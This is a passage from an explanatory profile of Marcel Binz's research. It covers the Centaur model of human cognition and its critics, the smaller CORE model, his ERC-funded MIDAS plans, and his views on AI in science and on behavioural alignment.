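| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | Cover story (training had spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
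| Logical reasoning | The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first two results are strong, although Psych-101 contained slot-machine tasks with more than three options. The third is harder to interpret. Its questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. A model that assigned each of five answers a 20% probability would score 1.61, so if the study kept that format, Centaur did no better than guessing. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

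### Simulated participants and brain scans

In all these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from that person's real history. Binz and colleagues say that letting a model play by itself, with its own choices added to the transcript, is a much stronger test. In the horizon task, simulated participants averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both groups showed similar levels of directed exploration. In the two-step task, the simulations showed the same range of players as the human data, from habitual to deliberative, with mixtures of the two.

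They also checked that Centaur did not predict everything well. In a study where participants guessed the moves of either a human or an artificial player in economic games, Centaur was right 64% of the time about the humans and 35% about the artificial player. The original participants showed the same pattern.

The last comparison used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted brain activity from each model's internal activity. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama at every layer they tested. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, the average correlation with brain activity rose by only 0.007 after fine-tuning, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

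The result from the two-step task may be weak evidence of how the brain works. Centaur predicted activity best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

### Does Centaur need the instructions?

The *Nature* paper appeared on 2 July 2025, and critics soon began testing its model, Centaur, which was free to download. Binz had invited such tests, telling the news site The Debrief that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community".

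Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of four experiments. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output J, or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses.

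The tests with missing or misleading instructions are weaker evidence than they look. The rest of the transcript still shows what each choice earned, which can reveal the task. It also shows that the person did not always press J, so a model trained to predict that person's choices would be expected to ignore an instruction to always press J.

The choices-only result is more damaging because almost nothing about the task remains. It fits the preprint's finding that Centaur lost its lead in two experiments when it could not use earlier choices. But Liu and Ding used the four tasks where Centaur had beaten the specialised models by the most. Centaur's predictions also became significantly worse in every altered version, so it had been using the deleted text.

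### Superhuman memory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) called Psych-101 a valuable resource but disputed Centaur's contribution to theory. In their own tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

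Centaur predicted new participants' responses in Psych-101's digit recall experiment much better than the specialised model did (0.55 against 0.94, where lower is better). A model can therefore fit human data well and still behave unlike a human when it does the task itself. Musslick (2025) concluded that Centaur is a significant step towards predicting behaviour but not yet a reliable simulator of participants. On this view, a simulator has to reproduce known effects and generalise beyond known experiments, but it doesn't have to explain anything, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

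Binz largely accepts this point in his later grant proposal. He writes that a good fit does not guarantee human-like behaviour, and he plans a benchmark to check whether models reproduce a broad set of established effects.

### Is prediction enough?

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if Centaur's simulations were perfect. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. A proper theory also rules out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory of memory, for instance, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern if it were in the data. And if Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know whether to blame the training data, the fine-tuning method or one of 70 billion parameters.

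Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player only partly answers Orr and colleagues. It shows that the trained model is tuned to people, but their concern is what the same method could have learned from other data.

Orr and colleagues also rejected the claim in the preprint's supplement that Centaur was the first model to meet most of the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a unified theory of cognition. One criterion is learning from the environment. Orr and colleagues object that Centaur's weights are frozen after training, while Binz and colleagues point to its good results in experiments that require learning. The two groups disagree about whether in-context learning counts, and if it does not, the meta-learned networks from Binz's earlier work would not count as learning either.

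In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models background information about the two-step task without fine-tuning them on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and the differences were not always statistically significant. Models without task-specific fine-tuning also aligned closely with brain activity. These findings undermine the idea that a good fit on this task, or a match with brain scans, reveals human-like processes, but they do not affect Centaur's results on the other experiments.

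Binz and colleagues had already moderated their claims. Orr and colleagues note that the preprint presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition, while the *Nature* paper uses the idea only in its conclusion and leaves a unified theory as the next step. Helmholtz Munich went further in its publicity piece, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, which presented Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. In his grant proposal, Binz cites Bowers and colleagues and agrees with his critics on the central point, calling Centaur a black box, "useful for many applications, but not explanatory in itself".

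### One task or many?

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr, Cranford and colleagues went on to dispute that Centaur covers many domains. They define a task to include the procedure used to carry it out. Centaur always follows the same procedure, taking in text and producing the next word fragment, so by this definition its 160 experiments are all the same task. The researchers argue that Centaur completes a story about someone taking part in an experiment, rather than taking part itself.

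The image of the story is apt and helps explain the model's superhuman memory, since a list of digits stays in its input however long the list is. The conclusion about domains depends heavily on the definition, which no model that used one procedure for everything would meet, however well it predicted people.

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether Centaur's training transfers to a new domain. They used nine published studies of how programmers understand code, a subject far from anything in Psych-101. Participants did tasks such as working out what a program would print or rating how readable it was. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85 (lower is better). Centaur was better in seven studies, slightly worse in one and not significantly different in the other.

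They also removed parts of the input, as Liu and Ding had done, and got a result more favourable to Centaur. Centaur generally gained more than Llama from the code and the task description and depended less on the participant's earlier answers. But its lead was largest when they removed all the information, probably because it had learned that participants tend to answer with a single character. Its overall advantage was small, and they did not compare it with a specialised model of programmers.

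### Using a black box to repair other models

The *Nature* paper also suggests using scientific regret minimization to get explanations from a black-box model, which predicts choices without explaining them. Researchers look for choices that the black box predicts well and an interpretable model gets wrong. Those choices can be predicted, so the interpretable model must be missing something.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on the Akaike information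 criterion, a measure similar to the Bayesian information criterion on which lower scores are better. Centaur scored 72.5.

The choices that only Centaur predicted had something in common: people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two heuristics from Binz's doctoral work:

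weights = s · (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − s) · (1, 1, 1, 1)

The first list gives the best expert the most weight, the second gives all four equal weight, and s sets the balance between the lists for each person. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. With s at 0.7, A scores 1 and B about 0.86, so the model favours A. With s at 0.5, B scores about 1.19, so the model favours B. The new model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can see how it works.

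A follow-up preprint, *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), develops the method further. According to Lehmen and colleagues, it repeatedly refines an interpretable model of a task until the model predicts nearly as well as Centaur. Centaur can be useful here even if it doesn't work like a mind, because it only has to show which choices are predictable. But each refined model explains only one task, so the unified theory Binz wanted has yet to be found.

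## What does he do now, and what has he said about AI?

Binz now leads his own group, Core Cognition, which is looking for such a theory. He returned to Tübingen on 1 October 2026, and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics announced the group's launch under the headline "Understanding Human Learning – with AI". The group lists three challenges on its website: building models of human cognition, learning from them, and turning that understanding into applications.

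Recruitment began in June with two advertisements from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. *PhD students* (2026) offered at least four years of funding, and *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026) offered up to six. Both list the same research directions: foundation models of human cognition, behaviour in naturalistic settings such as conversations and games, automated scientific discovery, and AI alignment.

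In September 2026, Binz also won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council, worth about €1.5 million over five years. The council funded 421 of 4,807 proposals (8.8%) in that round, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Marcel Binz Receives ERC Starting Grant for MIDAS*. His proposal named Helmholtz Munich as the host. The centre announced the grant and his move together, but did not say whether the money would go with him to Tübingen.

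### The plan for MIDAS

MIDAS stands for "Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale". Its first aim is to build models that predict and explain behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. In the proposal, Binz planned to start from the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and add human-like memory, learning rules and planning. Comparing versions would show which mental processes work across many tasks and which are specific to a few.

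The second aim is to develop ways of judging such models. Binz argues that testing predictions on new data, the usual method for neural networks, tends to favour flexible models over explanatory ones. He wants to make Bayesian model comparison the default. This method averages a model's fit over all its possible parameter values, so a model scores lower if only a few carefully chosen values work. He also plans to simulate behaviour from models with known mechanisms and check whether his methods can recover them.

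The third aim is to move beyond laboratory tasks. Binz wants to model human conversation and behaviour in a real-time 3D game, and to build a prototype dataset of people doing ordinary tasks on computers. He wrote in his application for the Tübingen post, *Max Planck Research Group Leader*, that companies currently collect almost all data of this kind.

The application also describes a plan to explain Centaur by finding a meaning for every neuron in the model. Binz wanted to do this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into parts people can interpret, and he called the result a "cognitive atlas". But in October 2026 he and Schulz published a different kind of model, which is far smaller than Centaur and does not use a transformer.

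### How CORE works

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), Binz and Schulz asked how much behaviour a few long-established principles of psychology can explain when combined in a single model. They called the model CORE, for Contextual Retrieval and Encoding.

CORE reads the transcript of an experimental session, including the instructions, the feedback and the participant's earlier responses. Software converts the text into phonemes, the sounds of speech, which some psychological models of speech perception also use. Each button has its own symbol, so the software never splits a button press into several sounds. Each phoneme then becomes a list of 128 numbers.

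The memory is a grid of numbers, H, which starts empty in every session. At each step t, CORE uses the current input to calculate four things:

- a key k, which works like the label on a file;
- a query q, which says what to look up;
- forgetting factors α, between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory survives;
- learning rates β, also between 0 and 1, which set how strongly to store something new.

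All four depend on the input, so the context determines what CORE stores, retrieves and forgets. The memory then changes as follows:

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) + diag(βₜ) vₜ kₜᵀ

The first term is the old memory after some forgetting, where diag(α) gives each feature its own forgetting factor. The second term links a new value v to the key k. That value is a prediction error, the difference between the input and what the memory already returns for the key:

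vₜ = xₜ − Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) kₜ

To read from memory, CORE computes yₜ = Hₜ qₜ. This returns the stored values, weighted by how closely their keys match the query.

A made-up example shows the effect, using a single number in place of each list and grid. The input, key and query are always 1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. At first the memory is empty, so the error is 1 and CORE stores half of it, 0.5. When the same input comes again, the memory has faded to 0.45. The error is 0.55, and adding half of that brings the memory to about 0.73. A third repetition brings it to about 0.83. Each repetition adds less because the memory already predicts more of the input.

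CORE has six layers, each with four of these memories side by side. Each layer adds its output to its input and passes the sum on. The model turns the last layer's result into a probability for each button.

The model has 452,608 parameters, while Centaur has about 150,000 times as many. Grid-like memories and learning from prediction errors both date back to the 1970s in psychology and related fields. Binz and Schulz also borrowed from recent machine-learning designs such as Gated Delta Networks, but kept only the computations that write to memory and read from it.

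### Better predictions than Centaur

The training data came from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201 in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101. It adds studies of children and adolescents and of people in different cultures, and records details such as participants' age and nationality.

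For CORE, Binz and Schulz kept only the experiments in which people responded by pressing buttons, which left 137 experiments from 62 studies. They trained the model on about seven million choices and tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions. The table shows the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, and the geometric mean probability each model assigned to people's actual choices.

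| Model | Total | Per choice | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 | 64% |
| Small transformer | 329,043 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 | 52% |

Centaur also scored 0.44 in the *Nature* paper, but on different data, so that match is a coincidence.

CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies, but the comparison favoured CORE, so the size of its lead is weak evidence about which design is better. CORE was trained on other sessions from every study in the test, whereas Centaur was trained only on the experiments in Psych-101, and Binz and Schulz don't describe retraining it. AI agents had also rewritten the transcripts, so even familiar experiments may have been worded differently from those in Centaur's training data. Some of the test sessions may have been in that data, however, which could have helped Centaur.

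The small transformer is a fairer comparison because it had a similar configuration and was trained on the same data. CORE beat it in all 62 studies. The transformer's input was word fragments instead of phonemes, but this probably explains little of the gap. When Binz and Schulz gave CORE word fragments too, its total rose by only 7,014, about a tenth of its lead. CORE also did better on the Bayesian comparison planned for MIDAS. They did not calculate that measure for Centaur because it is unclear how to account for its earlier training on text.

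All the test sessions came from the same studies as the training data, so the results show how well CORE predicts new participants in familiar experiments. This is the easier of the two tests used for Centaur. Binz and Schulz report no test of CORE on studies outside its training data, so there is better evidence that Centaur generalises to new experiments. They also trained CORE with a single random seed, the number that sets the random starting conditions. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much the scores depend on the seed.

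### Which principles matter?

Binz and Schulz then removed one component at a time:

| Change to CORE | Rise in negative log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|
| One layer instead of six | 0.165 |
| No forgetting | 0.023 |
| Word fragments instead of phonemes | 0.012 |
| Storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 0.007 |

They conclude, correctly, that CORE relies on all of its components, but the layers matter far more than the rest. Nearly every modern neural network has stacked layers, and removing five of CORE's six also removes most of its parameters, so this effect is weak evidence for a specifically psychological idea about levels of representation. Storing prediction errors, perhaps the idea most rooted in theories of learning, makes the smallest difference.

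### Simulated experiments

A good fit had not guaranteed human-like behaviour in Centaur, so Binz and Schulz also tested CORE in simulated experiments to check whether its choices showed the effects reported in the original studies. AI agents wrote a simulator and an analysis for each experiment. Binz and Schulz excluded effects that depended on variables such as reaction times or age, and effects that did not appear in the original human data under the new analysis. CORE reproduced 50 of the remaining 67 effects.

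| Area | Reproduced | Example of a human effect CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 | Seeing what the other option would have paid improves performance |
| Risky and delayed choices | 9 of 13 | Preferring the option that wins more often when both are equally good |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | More intuitive instructions lead to more planning |
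| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | Practising one rule at a time works better than mixing them |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | Spotting ungrammatical sentences more often than chance |

This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, and the result is impressive for such a small model. However, Binz and Schulz counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, even if it was much weaker or stronger in CORE than in people.

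Many of CORE's failures make sense. It was trained only on transcripts of experiments, so it lacks the knowledge of language and the world that people bring to them. It also has no mechanism for planning, and it failed to show the usual sign of planning in one of three versions of the two-step task. Six of the missed effects went in the right direction but were not significant. Some of these are fragile in people too, appearing only 65% to 85% of the time when Binz and Schulz drew new samples from the human data.

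One failure came from Binz's own doctoral research. In the hardest version of his alien competition, which had four features and no hints, CORE improved over the ten rounds but people did not.

### Can anyone read CORE?

Unlike Centaur's 70 billion parameters, some of CORE's internal quantities have a direct psychological meaning. For example, a forgetting factor of 0.9 means a memory fades to about a third of its strength after roughly nine phonemes. This fading typically takes eight phonemes in CORE's first layer and 43 in its fourth. Lower layers therefore seem to track the most recent input, while higher layers retain information for longer.

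Binz and Schulz also looked at experiments made up of several games. Bayesian theories predict that people learn less from each new observation as evidence builds up, and CORE's learning rates fell during a game in 89 of the 128 dimensions of one layer. According to event segmentation theory, people form a picture of the current event and reset it when a new one begins. In 94 of the 128 dimensions, CORE's memory became shorter at the start of a new game. Both patterns fit the theories, although about 64 dimensions would go in the predicted direction by chance if each were equally likely to go either way. The largest changes reported, including an 80% drop in memory length, come from single dimensions that the researchers picked because they changed the most.

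The model still learns how to turn an input into keys, queries, forgetting factors and learning rates, and no theory explains the transformations it learns. Binz and Schulz write that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". They see the model as a step between traditional cognitive models and black boxes, which seems fair. It partly meets Orr and colleagues' demand that a theory of cognition propose mechanisms, but it does not yet explain how all of them work.

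### AI in the laboratory

In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' November 2026 interview *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, Binz said that AI had become markedly better at programming and scientific work around the start of the year. "I hardly write code myself anymore", he said. Instead, he describes the task to an AI assistant and checks the result. He thinks agents make fewer mistakes than people in tedious work, such as putting data from different experiments into one format, but still enough that someone has to check.

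He made a similar point in an earlier Helmholtz Munich interview, *AI in Science*, where he predicted that researchers would spend less time gathering information and more time verifying it. He also wanted universities to teach students how language models work and how to use them responsibly.

That interview followed a debate he led in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* Schulz and his co-authors argued that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors disagreed, arguing that people often misuse and overhype language models and that science should focus on more specialised tools that are easier to interpret. Marco Marelli's group stressed using the models responsibly and being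 open about what they had contributed. Gershman and Botvinick wanted humans to remain responsible for deciding where science should go.

Binz favours open models, which researchers can download and run themselves. In his application, he called the move away from proprietary models an issue "close to my heart", and he has co-written a tutorial on using open models in behavioural science. In the Helmholtz interview, he said academia cannot rely on big companies to build open models and needs its own infrastructure. He thought the biggest obstacle was attracting and keeping people who can build them. For sensitive or confidential information, such as papers under review, he would allow only open models that run on local computers.

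Binz is a committed supporter of open models, but he also uses proprietary AI in his work. For CORE, he and Schulz checked the new transcripts with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and his job advertisements mention Claude Code, a programming tool from the same company. Checking the transcripts this way does not break his rule about confidential data, since they have published them.

### What he means by alignment

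The job advertisements list AI alignment as a research direction without explaining it. In safety research, the term usually means making AI systems act in line with human preferences and values. In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues study behavioural alignment, which is how closely a model's responses resemble people's. They describe this as distinct from the safety meaning but related to it. Binz has also co-written a paper on representational alignment, which compares how people and neural networks represent images internally. A model could score well on either measure and still give harmful advice.

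The Psych-201 paper compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. In three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), this post-training nearly always made the models worse at predicting human responses. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. These effects are small by the usual standards but very consistent. Binz and colleagues did not test commercial systems such as ChatGPT or Claude.

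The gap has also grown. For instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often than before, which less varied answers alone would not explain.

Binz and colleagues suggest that another cause is reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, whereas a base model picks up people's heuristics and systematic mistakes from text. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly. Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, which is also post-trained, predicted people better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur.

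They also tested the popular shortcut of telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and so on before asking it to predict that person's responses. This made almost no difference. The result is a reason to doubt that language models can stand in for particular people, although the method may still work for averages across a population.

Binz agreed to present these findings at a 2026 workshop on AI alignment, whose organisers included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In their proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues linked his talk to the questions of what AI systems should be aligned with and what human feedback really measures. The second question is close to Binz's earlier work. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that the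 biases psychologists have found in human choices also distort those judgements.

Binz does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.
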